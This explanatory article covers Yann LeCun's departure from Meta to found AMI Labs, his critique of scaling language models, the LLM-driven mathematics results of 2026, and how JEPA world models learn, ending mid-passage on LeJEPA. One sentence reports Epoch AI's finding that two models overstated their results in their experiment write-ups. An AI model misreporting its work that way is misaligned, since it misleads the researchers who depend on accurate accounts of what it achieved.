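# Yann LeCun's interviews on leaving Meta to found Advanced Machine Intelligence

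## Why LeCun left Meta, and the interviews he gave about it

Yann LeCun, a French-American computer scientist and one of the founders of modern AI, worked at Meta, Facebook's parent company, from December 2013 to the end of 2025. In November 2025 he announced that he was leaving to start his own company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. In interviews over the following weeks, he explained the company's purpose, called the technology behind ChatGPT a dead end on the way to human-level AI, and rejected the view that AI will take over or destroy humanity.

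Much of his disagreement with Meta was about large language models and world models. A large language model (LLM), the basis of chatbots and most AI agents, is a neural network (a program that learns from examples) trained mainly to predict the next piece of text. A world model is a learned model that predicts how a situation will change, including as a result of the system's own actions. An LLM will complete "the glass slid off the" with "table", while a world model should predict from a camera's view where the glass ends up if a robot arm pushes it. In a February 2025 talk, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun described world models as "mental models of how the world works", learned from sensory input such as video. He was already calling this research AMI at Meta. He pronounces the name like the French word for "friend" and prefers it to "artificial general intelligence"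 because he thinks human intelligence is quite specialized.

### Twelve years at Meta

LeCun began working on neural networks in the 1980s, when few researchers thought they had a future. At AT&T Bell Labs he developed convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns across an entire image. Banks used his system to read handwritten checks, and at one point it processed 10 to 20 percent of all checks in the United States, according to *The rise of Yann LeCun, the 65-year-old NYU professor* (Smith, 2025). He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) likens the award to a Nobel Prize for computer science.

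Mark Zuckerberg recruited LeCun in 2013 to set up a research lab at Facebook, now called Fundamental AI Research (FAIR). LeCun set three conditions, according to *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*, Heikkilä's interview with him for the Financial Times: he would keep his professorship at New York University, he would not move to California, and the lab would publish its results. Zuckerberg agreed to all three, but the commitment to publish later came under strain.

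Meta scrambled to respond after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. FAIR's Paris lab created the company's LLM, Llama, in 2023, according to Sifted's *Yann LeCun taps European talent for new startup* (2025). Zuckerberg also set up a separate generative AI unit, which built the later versions. LeCun stayed at FAIR, but he argued for letting anyone download Llama 2. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that at the VivaTech conference in 2026, he recalled Meta's leadership debating the question every week before Zuckerberg agreed with him.

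Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. It fell short of expectations, and critics accused the company of gaming the tests developers use to compare models. LeCun told Heikkilä that Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved in this" and sidelined the whole generative AI organization. In June Meta invested in Scale AI, a company whose contractors label training data, and hired its 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Smith puts the investment at $14.3 billion, which The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* rounds to $14 billion and Heikkilä to $15 billion. LeCun, who had reported to Meta's chief product officer, Chris Cox, now reported to Wang. That same month, Fortune (2025) speculated about whether he would be marginalized.

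FAIR was also in decline. Smith recalls that former employees had told Fortune earlier in the year that the lab was "dying a slow death". LeCun said at VivaTech that Zuckerberg had created TBD Lab to bridge FAIR and the Llama organization, and that the group drew FAIR into its own short-term objectives. Huang and Weinberg report in *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir* that Meta also put FAIR's research through an additional review before publication, which annoyed members of the lab. In October the company cut about 600 AI jobs, including those of some senior FAIR directors.

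On 11 November the Financial Times, citing people familiar with his conversations, reported that LeCun planned to leave. He later said the leak had "pushed us to accelerate the calendar". Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025) reported that he told colleagues in a memo on 19 November that he would leave at the end of the year. He announced it on LinkedIn the same day. In the post, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Yann Lecun exits company* (2025), he said the startup would continue the AMI research he had pursued at FAIR and New York University, and that Meta would be a partner.

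### The interviews

These are the main occasions on which he explained himself:

- **4 December 2025, AI-Pulse, Paris.** LeCun spoke on stage at Station F, before an audience that Scaleway's *ai-PULSE 2025* (2025) puts at more than 1,600. Aude Durand, deputy chief executive of the French telecoms group iliad, moderated, and Pim de Witte, who runs another world-model startup, shared the stage. LeCun was still a Meta employee.
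- **15 December 2025, The Information Bottleneck.** This is a podcast of an hour and fifty minutes, mostly on the technical argument. The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025) is where he called the plan of reaching superintelligence through more LLM training "complete bullshit".
- **2 January 2026, Financial Times.** Heikkilä met him in December for a lunch of three and a half hours at Pavyllon, a Paris restaurant. Language Log's *Chomsky and the origins of AI research* (2026) confirms the date of publication. It is the most personal of the interviews and the source of nearly everything quotable about Meta.
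- **22 January 2026, MIT Technology Review.** LeCun spoke online from his Paris apartment, and MIT Technology Review printed edited questions and answers, with more on the company and less on the quarrel.

LeCun then gave an interview to the New York Times, which NYU (2026) lists under 26 January, and repeated his warning of a "dead end". He spoke with the journalist Steven Levy at VivaTech in mid-June; Fortune (2026) places the conference in the week before its 25 June newsletter.

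LeCun was raising money during the December interviews. On 19 December, Smith (2025) reported talks that would value the company at about $3.5 billion before its launch. *Yann LeCun confirms his new ‘world model’ startup, reportedly seeks $5B+ valuation* (Bort, 2025) gave a higher figure in its headline the same day. So when he told an audience that the whole industry was taking the wrong approach, he was also making a case for investing in his company. That is a reason to discount his confidence a little, but not much reason to doubt his sincerity, because he had been saying the same about LLMs for years while working at Meta, which was building them.

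### The reasons he gave

The reason LeCun gave first, and kept giving, was that many of AMI's applications lay outside Meta's commercial interests, as he wrote in the LinkedIn post. At AI-Pulse, according to Sifted, he said that Zuckerberg "really likes" the project and that the two of them had reached this conclusion together over several months. He gave MIT Technology Review the examples of a jet engine, a steel mill and a chemical plant with thousands of sensors. He said that no existing technique can model such a system as a whole, but that a world model could learn from the sensor readings and predict how the system will behave.

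This explanation blames nobody, which was convenient for a founder who wanted Meta as a partner. LeCun said at AI-Pulse that Meta was not an investor (Kantouar, 2025, *Meta Is a Partner, Not an Investor in AMI*). But the explanation was not only tactful. Meta had also shut down FAIR's robotics group, which LeCun called a strategic mistake, and robots are one of the most obvious uses for a model of the physical world.

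LeCun was less careful over lunch with Heikkilä, and said that staying had become politically difficult. Part of the trouble predated Wang's arrival. Zuckerberg had pressed the generative AI unit to ship faster, communication with the researchers broke down, and the unit chose things that were "essentially safe and proved" over FAIR's new ideas. The recruits who then joined the superintelligence effort were "completely LLM-pilled", meaning convinced that ever larger LLMs lead to superintelligence. LeCun thinks this won't work because text contains too little information about the physical world. He was sure that many people at Meta, "including perhaps Alex", wanted him to stop saying so publicly, but he said he was "not gonna change my mind because some dude thinks I'm wrong".

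Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) objected that LeCun was arguing about the wrong thing. It argued that every large technology company now needs good LLMs, whether or not they lead to superintelligence, and that for Meta the word "superintelligence" is "really just marketing". This seems largely right as a defense of Zuckerberg's spending, but it is a much weaker argument against LeCun's decision to leave. If Meta's task was to catch up on LLMs, a researcher who wanted to work on something else had all the more reason to do it elsewhere.

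LeCun had to report to Wang, who was less than half his age, but he denied that this had affected his work: "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do." He also called Wang "young" and "inexperienced", and said that Wang learns fast and knows what he doesn't know, but has never practiced research and has no sense of what would attract or repel a researcher. These remarks suggest that the new hierarchy was at least partly why he left. According to Gizmodo's *Yann LeCun Leaves Meta to Create ‘Independent Entity’*, Bloomberg's sources said at the time that LeCun had clashed with others inside the company, and that Meta had begun to keep him out of view in favor of its recent hires.

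Secrecy was another of LeCun's reasons for leaving. "Open research is the best way to make fast progress," he said at AI-Pulse, adding that the best scientists will not join a lab that forbids them to talk about their work. He told MIT Technology Review that American AI companies were growing less transparent as competition rose, and that this was a strategic error. He said only that we would see what course Meta itself took. By June he was more direct, and listed talk of restricting publications among his reasons for leaving. Of the reasons that reflect badly on Meta, this one has the best outside support, since Huang and Weinberg reported the tighter review of FAIR's papers while he was still there. The issue also concerned the terms on which he had joined.

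### Sharp in one interview, mild in the others

Twenty days after the Financial Times published its lunch interview with him, LeCun sounded much more conciliatory in an interview with MIT Technology Review. Asked whether there were hard feelings, he answered that people make their decisions rationally and that there was no reason to be upset. He said Meta might even be AMI's first customer. He also said FAIR had been extremely successful at research, but Meta had been less successful at turning it into technology and products. At VivaTech he again said he was not bitter, and that he was on good terms with Zuckerberg and with Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer.

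LeCun was harsher in the Financial Times interview than in the accounts he gave before and after it. He had been just as mild at AI-Pulse on 4 December, while still on Meta's payroll, so the later mildness wasn't simply a matter of cooling off. The accounts don't conflict much on substance. In both January interviews he complained that Meta had failed to use FAIR's work, angrily in one and politely in the other. Even over lunch with the Financial Times, he granted that Zuckerberg liked his research, as he had said at AI-Pulse. In the milder accounts he left out Wang's inexperience and the Llama 4 test results.

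The VivaTech account is probably the best guide to why he left. It attributes his departure to a reorganization that pulled a long-term research lab into short-term work. This fits what former FAIR employees were saying before he resigned, and it doesn't depend on judgments about anyone's character.

### The Llama 4 results, and the replies

In his most damaging remark, LeCun told Heikkilä that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit". He said the team had got better scores by using different models for different benchmarks, the standard tests companies use to compare their systems. A developer reading the published scores would wrongly assume that one model had achieved them all.

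One instance became public within days of the release. On LMArena's leaderboard, people compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that it had not released. That version came second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, as the independent researcher Simon Willison told The Verge in a report that the AI Incident Database reproduces. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also said it would test the public version and change its rules. Meta replied that it experiments with many kinds of versions and that this one was tuned for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena did not forbid customized entries and that Meta had labeled its entry "Experimental", though Meta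 did not warn that the scores did not apply to the model people could download.

Meta's denial in April 2025 addressed a different charge, made by anonymous critics, that the company had trained Llama 4 on the test questions. Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* reproduces the post in which Ahmad Al-Dahle, who headed generative AI at Meta, wrote that this was "simply not true and we would never do that". He attributed the uneven quality that users were seeing to software that still needed stabilizing. LeCun described the use of different models for different benchmarks, so his remark and Al-Dahle's denial can both be true.

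LeCun seems to have had little first-hand knowledge of the testing. In October 2025 he said that he had almost no involvement with the Llama models, and The Decoder reports him as saying that he had almost nothing to do with the LLM project after the first Llama. He was a senior colleague with good access to the people involved, but he hadn't run the tests himself. The LMArena episode supports his account for one leaderboard, but his word is the main evidence for the broader claim that the team switched models across several benchmarks.

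Meta appears not to have responded publicly to the interview, but Wang did so graciously four months later on the Core Memory podcast, in *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck* (2026). He called LeCun "a notable, very outspoken person", according to Business Insider's *Alexandr Wang wants AI's feuding leaders to take a chill pill* (2026), and said the two had met in India a few weeks after LeCun's remark about his inexperience. LeCun had also congratulated Wang's division on Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, treated the model as a test of Zuckerberg's whole bet. Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) judged it Meta's most credible model yet, but reported that Wang still faced criticism over his experience a year into the job.

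## His case against scaling language models, and how it has fared since

LeCun disagreed with the "LLM-pilled" recruits at Meta about whether companies can reach human-level AI by making LLMs bigger and training them longer. By human-level AI he means machines as good as people in every domain where people are good. He told MIT Technology Review that in one sense nobody has oversold LLMs, because they are extremely useful to anyone who writes, does research or programs. But he said it was simply false that scaling them up would eventually bring them to human level.

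### What he thinks LLMs lack

An LLM can assign a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next because its vocabulary is finite. Nobody can do this for the next frame of a video, because the possible frames are practically endless and most of their detail is unpredictable. In LeCun and Manyika, LeCun says the usual workaround, cutting video into small squares and feeding them to a large model as if they were words, "doesn't work that well". Video generators do produce convincing clips, but according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, he said at the RAISE Summit in Paris in July 2026 that they do it by inventing plausible details. This objection seems weaker than he thinks, because a generator that invents a plausible way for a glass to fall has learned something about falling, even if it gets the details of how the glass breaks wrong.

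He also objects to agents, LLM-based programs that take actions such as running code or booking travel, because an LLM chooses an action without first predicting its consequences. In a spring lecture, he called this "a very bad way to produce an action", and perhaps a dangerous one (Brown University, 2026). The objection is strongest where mistakes could do serious harm, since a system in charge of a chemical plant, for example, can't learn by trial and error. A coding agent doesn't need to foresee very much because it can run its program, read the error message and try again.

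AI companies try to fill the gaps with post-training, in which experts write example answers for an LLM to imitate or rate the answers it gives. LeCun told Manyika that the supply of possible questions is infinite and that covering more of them gets "ridiculously expensive". Eventually, he said, someone asks a question the training missed, and a system that seemed amazingly smart "suddenly looks totally stupid".

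He is just as unimpressed by chains of thought, the long written reasoning that newer models produce before they answer. He thinks of reasoning as a search through possible solutions, done in a mental model of the situation and not in words. He told Gamble, an investor in AMI Labs, in *AI for the Real World* that chain of thought is "a very, very inefficient way" of pushing a next-word predictor toward that kind of search. But he also pointed out to Manyika that programs and mathematical proofs are special, because a computer can run or check them. Engineers can therefore have the system grade its own attempts without a human. This explains much of what LLMs did in 2026.

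### The four-year-old and the internet

LeCun's favorite argument is a calculation that he used in December 2025 and has repeated since. A large LLM trains on about 30 trillion tokens, which at 3 bytes each is roughly 10^14 bytes. That is nearly all the text publicly available on the internet, and he told Gamble that a person would need about 400,000 years to read it.

He then works out how long a child would take to see the same amount. The optic nerve of each eye has about a million fibers, and each fiber carries about one byte per second, so the two eyes together deliver 2 megabytes a second. At that rate 10^14 bytes is 50 million seconds, or about 14,000 hours (he says 15,000). A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. So a small child has already taken in as much data through the eyes as the largest LLMs get from text. (The Decoder gives the rate as 20 megabytes a second,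 which would make the total ten times too large.)

The obvious objection is that the number of bytes doesn't measure the amount of information. One moment of video looks much like the next, while the writer of a page of text has already left out most of what didn't matter. LeCun grants that video is redundant but replies that redundancy is what a system can learn from. He has a point, since pure noise has no redundancy and nobody can learn anything from it. But redundancy alone isn't enough, because a child who stared at a blank wall for four years would receive 10^14 highly redundant bytes and learn very little.

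Children born blind are another difficulty for his argument. They still grow up with human intelligence despite getting almost none of this visual data, which suggests that the number of bytes isn't what matters. They also touch things, hear and move around, so the example counts against the importance of vision much more than against that of physical experience.

The larger problem is that LeCun's conclusion doesn't follow from the arithmetic. "We're never going to get to human-level AI by just training on text," he told Gamble. But if the child and the LLM receive about the same amount of data, the amount can't explain why only the child learns to clear a table. The argument needs the further premise that text leaves out something about the physical world that no amount of additional text would supply. That premise may well be true, but the arithmetic doesn't show it.

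Even with that premise, the conclusion applies only to models trained solely on text. LeCun himself told MIT Technology Review that the latest systems are no longer pure LLMs but combine an LLM with other parts, such as perception systems and code for specific problems. He expects the LLM to become a sort of orchestrator. Someone could accept every number in his comparison and still think that such combinations will reach human-level AI.

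### Moravec's paradox, and whether LLMs understand

Moravec's paradox gives LeCun better support for the missing premise. The computer scientist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that tasks people find easy, such as seeing and getting around, are hard for computers, and vice versa. Computers could do calculus decades ago, but no robot has the agility of a cat. LeCun also often points out that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, which he thinks is possible because the teenager already knows so much about how the world behaves.

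One of LeCun's examples is an object on a table. If you push the table, the object moves too. Everybody knows this, so hardly anybody writes it down. LeCun says that when an LLM gets such a question right, it is recalling the answer because someone trained it on questions of that kind.

This charge is hard to refute one question at a time, because a critic can attribute any correct answer to training. Testing it requires problems whose answers could not have been in the training data. Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, appealed to such problems when he debated LeCun in December 2025. Pioneer Works' *Deep Thoughts of Artificial Minds* presents the debate, which was part of the Scientific Controversies series. Brown argued that LLMs do understand, though imperfectly. LeCun called their understanding "superficial" because it has no grounding in physical reality, according to TeamDay's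 *Do LLMs Understand?*.

The Decoder reports that Brown compared next-token prediction to evolution. Maximizing offspring is a very simple rule, yet at a large enough scale it produced brains, and predicting the next token might work the same way. He said that models already solve Math Olympiad problems that were not in their training data. Researchers who look inside them find pathways for doing mathematics that nobody programmed. He saw no sign that progress was leveling off.

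LeCun answered partly from history. According to notes in Thoughtful Technologist's *Do LLMs Understand?*, he had seen three generations of researchers wrongly announce that human-level intelligence was near. That record is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts, but it is weak evidence that this particular method will fail. One of his examples, the General Problem Solver of the 1950s, stalled because the number of possibilities it had to search grew exponentially, as he explained to Manyika. The dispute is over whether LLMs face an equally hard obstacle. Brown's Olympiad problems are more direct evidence, and they show that LLMs don't rely on recall alone. But those problems are mathematical, while LeCun's table example requires physical common sense.

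### The monoculture, and how long he thinks it will take

LeCun says the largest AI companies keep building LLMs, despite the flaw he sees in them, because Silicon Valley is a monoculture. At RAISE he called it "a trench that everybody is digging", which no company dares to leave for fear of falling behind the others. He tells university researchers to stay away from LLMs altogether. He told MIT Technology Review that they can't match the companies' computing power, and he thinks work on LLMs is now product development rather than research.

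This describes the companies' products better than their researchers' beliefs. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, named world models and continual learning (learning all the time rather than only in occasional training runs) among the things still needed for AGI (Bouchard, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*). At Davos in January he said that today's systems were "nowhere near" human-level AI, and Fortune (2026) put him on LeCun's side. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, also expects that breakthroughs beyond the current paradigm will be necessary, and thinks they will probably come within 5 to 20 years (Ojha, *The Man Who Can't Be Moved*). Google DeepMind and Nvidia are also working on world models, Genie 3 and Cosmos respectively, though LeCun would object that neither is built his way.

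LeCun's timeline is close to Noam Brown's. In December he said that at best we might have something near human intelligence, or perhaps a dog's, in five to ten years, and that it could take twenty years or more. He thinks reaching the level of a dog is the hardest step, as one would expect from someone who takes Moravec's paradox seriously. He was scathing only about people who predict human-level AI within a year or two, whom he called "completely delusional". Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said the same month that a "minimal AGI", able to handle many human cognitive tasks, could arrive as early as 2028. LeCun is therefore cautious about the date but not an outlier, and he disagrees with his colleagues far more about how to get there.

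### The argument with Hassabis about "general" intelligence

LeCun also said on The Information Bottleneck podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his argument that humans only imagine they are general. He said evolution made us good at what our species needed, and that we are terrible at chess because we can't hold enough possible moves in memory. He told Manyika that a $30 gadget can beat us at it.

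Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any real system must specialize to some degree, but argued that the brain and today's large AI models are approximately Turing machines, idealized computers that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. He said both can therefore, in principle, learn anything computable. He also found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess.

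Neither man's theoretical argument is very persuasive. LeCun appeals to the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning method beats the others when averaged over every possible problem. But nearly all of those problems are random noise that nobody would want to solve. Hassabis's argument assumes unlimited time and memory, which no brain has. His remark about inventing chess is more persuasive, because it concerns what people have done outside the conditions they evolved in.

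The dispute is mostly about vocabulary. LeCun told Manyika that he objects to "the word general", and that he has no doubt machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. His case against LLMs does not depend on this dispute.

### What LLMs did in 2026

A few months after these interviews, AI systems began to settle famous problems in mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede report in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that in May an AI system disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the decades-old Jacobian conjecture, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports. De Toffoli and Duede also report that in September OpenAI released a proof that settled the Navier-Stokes problem, about the equations of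 fluid flow, and in October it released hundreds of further results.

Then on 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. He wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof ran to 17 million lines, and independent mathematicians had verified it with several proof-checkers by the next day. Hardly anyone can read the proof, which is 60,000 pages long according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge admitted that his first figure, over 250,000 pages, was a joke.

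These results came from the technology LeCun calls a dead end. Claude is an LLM with a great deal of further training. The mathematician Collas (2026) wrote in August that LLMs had begun refuting old conjectures and solving open problems for a few thousand dollars' worth of tokens, and Physics World describes an Erdős problem that someone solved just by prompting an LLM. Lean, an ordinary computer program, checks proofs automatically, and LeCun had said that this kind of checking makes proofs a special case.

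In software, too, LLM agents now do work that would take a skilled person days or longer. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days.

LeCun's charge that LLMs merely recall their training fails for mathematics, because a model can't recall a proof that nobody had found. The charge also does badly by his own definition of intelligence. In May 2026, The Decoder reported him saying that month that LLMs are not intelligent because real intelligence means solving new problems without prior training. He cited a line attributed to the psychologist Jean Piaget, "Intelligence is not what you know, it's what you do when you don't know." LLMs have trained on a great deal of mathematics, but so have mathematicians, and nobody had trained either of them on how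 to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

The best defense of LeCun here is that Claude had help. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided the work over months and that current AI could not have done it alone. This is a fair point about the Riemann proof, but it doesn't apply to the Erdős problem that was solved by direct prompting.

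*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports a test more favorable to LeCun. Epoch asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their scores are weak evidence that they can invent one. The test supports LeCun's doubts about novelty, but his explanation doesn't easily account for the result. The task didn't involve noisy video, and AI research is done in code, which is made of the discrete symbols he thinks LLMs handle well.

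### Robots and driverless cars

LeCun's case looks much stronger in the physical world. He told MIT Technology Review that humanoid robots that dance or do kung fu follow preplanned movements, and that "absolutely nobody" knows how to make them smart enough to be useful. Companies need huge amounts of data from human operators for each task, and the robots cope poorly with small changes in their surroundings. Gamble describes the same limits in the dominant approach to robotics, which uses models that turn images and instructions directly into motor commands. Skilled operators can record only so many hours, and what a model learns on one robot arm transfers badly to another. Gamble has a financial interest in the alternative, but LeCun's opponents have produced nothing in household robotics comparable to the proofs.

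LeCun's claim about driverless cars is harder to defend. He told MIT Technology Review that we have no truly autonomous car, though Waymo's cars give more than half a million rides a week with nobody at the wheel. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles and found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But LeCun usually says "level five", meaning a car that can drive anywhere a person can. He is right by that standard, because Waymo operates only in selected areas.

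On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country. The company said no one was hurt. The episode fits LeCun's picture of systems that do well only in familiar situations, since most teenagers with a few weeks of driving practice would have understood what a row of police cars meant.

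Waymo's safety record doesn't tell us much about LLMs, however, because its cars depend mainly on networks trained on driving and sensor data, with language models in a supporting role. The record does show that engineers can make a lot of progress on machines that act in the physical world without giving them human-level understanding, though the cars need far more practice than a teenager learning to drive.

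### Did he move the line?

LeCun responded to the year's results by distinguishing tasks that rely on manipulating symbols from those that don't. He told Gamble in mid-2026 that LLMs work well in coding and math because "the mere manipulation of symbols" is the basis of reasoning there, but that they are "never going to get there" for everyday common sense and planning. In July he said at RAISE that LLMs can pass the bar exam and write code but are "completely useless, essentially" for real signals such as video or readings from industrial sensors. He still made the same distinction in Seoul in October, according to the Chinese portal 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026).

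LeCun made his main point before any of these proofs, so it would be unfair to suspect him of redrawing it around whatever LLMs had just achieved. He distinguished discrete words from continuous reality in his December 2025 debate with Adam Brown, and he had singled out code and mathematics before the Navier-Stokes and Riemann results. The July version restates the distinction.

He has softened his position on reasoning, though. In January he told MIT Technology Review that LLMs can't really reason or plan because they lack a model of the world, and the published interview contains no exception for mathematics or code. By the middle of the year he allowed that in those two fields symbol manipulation more or less is reasoning. This makes his claim narrower and easier to defend, but he understates how much he has conceded, since most of the work of building AI systems, including his own, is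 mathematics or code.

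## What the company set out to build, and what it has shown so far

LeCun founded AMI Labs to develop the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), his alternative to predicting words or pixels. He proposed it in 2022 and worked on it at Meta. A JEPA learns to predict a summary of what comes next that leaves out unpredictable details.

### How a JEPA learns

Training starts with two related observations, x and y, such as an earlier and a later moment of a video. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns each of them into a representation, a list of numbers that keeps some details of the input and drops others. A second network, the predictor, then guesses the representation of y from the representation of x. The loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible, is the squared distance between the guess and the target:

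loss = ‖P(E(x)) − E(y)‖²

E is the encoder and P is the predictor. If the target is (2, 5) and the guess is (2, 3), the loss is 0² + 2² = 4. Training adjusts the networks slightly to reduce the loss, over and over, on a huge number of examples. A generative model would have to produce every pixel of y.

On The Information Bottleneck podcast, LeCun used Jupiter to explain why he wants to drop details. The planet is complicated, but an astronomer needs only six numbers to predict where it will be, three for its current position and three for its velocity. In LeCun and Manyika, he makes the same point about a gas. Anyone can calculate its pressure from its volume, temperature and amount without knowing where any molecule is.

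No one specifies which six numbers a JEPA should keep, so the loss has to determine them. Suppose a ball hits a post and bounces to −1 or +1 with equal odds. The predictor's best guess is 0, which is off by 1 every time. If the encoder stops recording which way the ball went, the error disappears. LeCun wants the encoder to discard unpredictable details like the ripples on a pond, but a robot that has to catch the ball needs its direction. Similarly, the operator of a chemical plant cares about rare faults that look like noise until something breaks.

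One answer is a predictor that gives a range of possible futures. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, researchers have designed a "variational JEPA" that does this, but have tested it only in theory and in toy experiments.

### Collapse, and how to prevent it

The system can get the loss to zero even more easily if the encoder outputs (1, 1) for every input, whether the glass is on the table or in pieces on the floor. The target is then always (1, 1), the predictor learns to output (1, 1), and the loss is 0² + 0² = 0, even though the system has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. Models that reconstruct their input avoid it, because a constant doesn't contain enough information to redraw a picture.

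LeCun listed several remedies on the podcast. The oldest is contrastive training, in which engineers also show the system pairs that don't belong together and penalize it for giving them similar representations. This works, but a long representation can go wrong in so many ways that covering them takes a huge number of mismatched pairs.

VICReg (variance-invariance-covariance regularization) doesn't use mismatched pairs. It adds a penalty when any number in the representation stops varying from one example to the next, as happens with the constant encoder. It adds another when two of the numbers vary together and so carry overlapping information.

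The newest, SIGReg (sketched isotropic Gaussian regularization), pushes the representations of all the examples toward an isotropic Gaussian, a round cloud with the same bell-curve spread in every direction. Checking the cloud's shape directly is impractical in hundreds of dimensions, so SIGReg projects the cloud onto many random lines and tests whether the points on each line form a bell curve. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) show that VICReg amounts to a weaker version of this, which checks only the average and the spread. They advise against this weaker version because a representation can pass those checks and still be degenerate.

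### Planning with a world model

To plan, the system needs a predictor that also takes an action as input. Suppose a robot's gripper is at 0 centimeters and the cup is at 10. The predictor estimates that three possible movements would leave the gripper at 4, 9 and 13, which are 6, 1 and 3 centimeters from the cup. The system makes the second movement, takes a new picture and plans again. For a longer plan, it runs the predictor forward several steps for each sequence of actions and chooses the sequence predicted to end closest to the goal.

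A system like this can attempt tasks it never trained on, which is its main appeal to LeCun. But success depends on the model's predictions being right and on someone being able to express the goal as a mathematical function to minimize.

### V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm

The best public test of this approach is still V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, while LeCun was there. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder with a billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid patches of each clip and had the predictor fill in the representations of the missing parts. Their loss adds up absolute differences instead of squared ones. To prevent collapse, they used another method, computing the targets with a slow-moving average of the encoder's earlier versions, which training never adjusts directly.

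The team then froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm and a record of its movements. They ran the resulting model on arms in two labs absent from the training data. The robot's goal was a photograph of the desired outcome, and the system minimized the distance between the predicted representation and the photograph's.

For comparison, they used Octo, a 2024 model that imitates recorded robot movements. These are the success rates, averaged over the two labs, with ten trials of each task in each lab:

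| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grip a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grip a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

This is a good result for 62 hours of robot video, though the percentages are rough. The arm gripped the box in only 5 of 20 trials, yet in 13 of 20 it picked the box up and placed it, which also requires gripping it.

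The planning was also much more limited than LeCun's description of the method suggests. In the tests for which the paper gives the planning settings, the system planned only one movement ahead, and each movement covered at most about 13 centimeters. For picking and placing, the researchers set the order of the stages themselves by supplying extra photographs of the intermediate ones, and the system switched from one photograph to the next after a fixed number of steps.

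Assran and colleagues acknowledge that prediction errors build up over longer plans and that the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. LeCun told Manyika that his answer is a hierarchy of models in which the higher levels drop more detail and predict further ahead. V-JEPA 2's robot planner has no such hierarchy. It was also sensitive to camera position, and the team tried several positions by hand before finding one that worked.

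The comparison with Nvidia's Cosmos, which predicts by generating video, is more favorable to LeCun. The researchers had both models plan in the same way on the same graphics card. Cosmos took 4 minutes to choose each movement and V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds. V-JEPA 2 also considered ten times as many candidates in that time, so it was about 150 times faster per candidate. It placed the cup in 80 percent of trials and the box in 50 percent, while Cosmos never managed either. (They tied at 20 percent on gripping the box.)

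This is the best evidence that predicting pixels is wasteful when the aim is to choose an action. It isn't conclusive, because the Meta team adapted Cosmos for the test themselves and knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with it. A Cosmos specialist might have got better results.

### LeJEPA, and the theory since

LeCun's last big paper on the method before he announced his departure was LeJEPA, short for Latent-Euclidean JEPA, in November 2025. It replaces the various tricks against collapse with SIGReg:

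loss = (1 − λ) × prediction loss + λ × SIGReg

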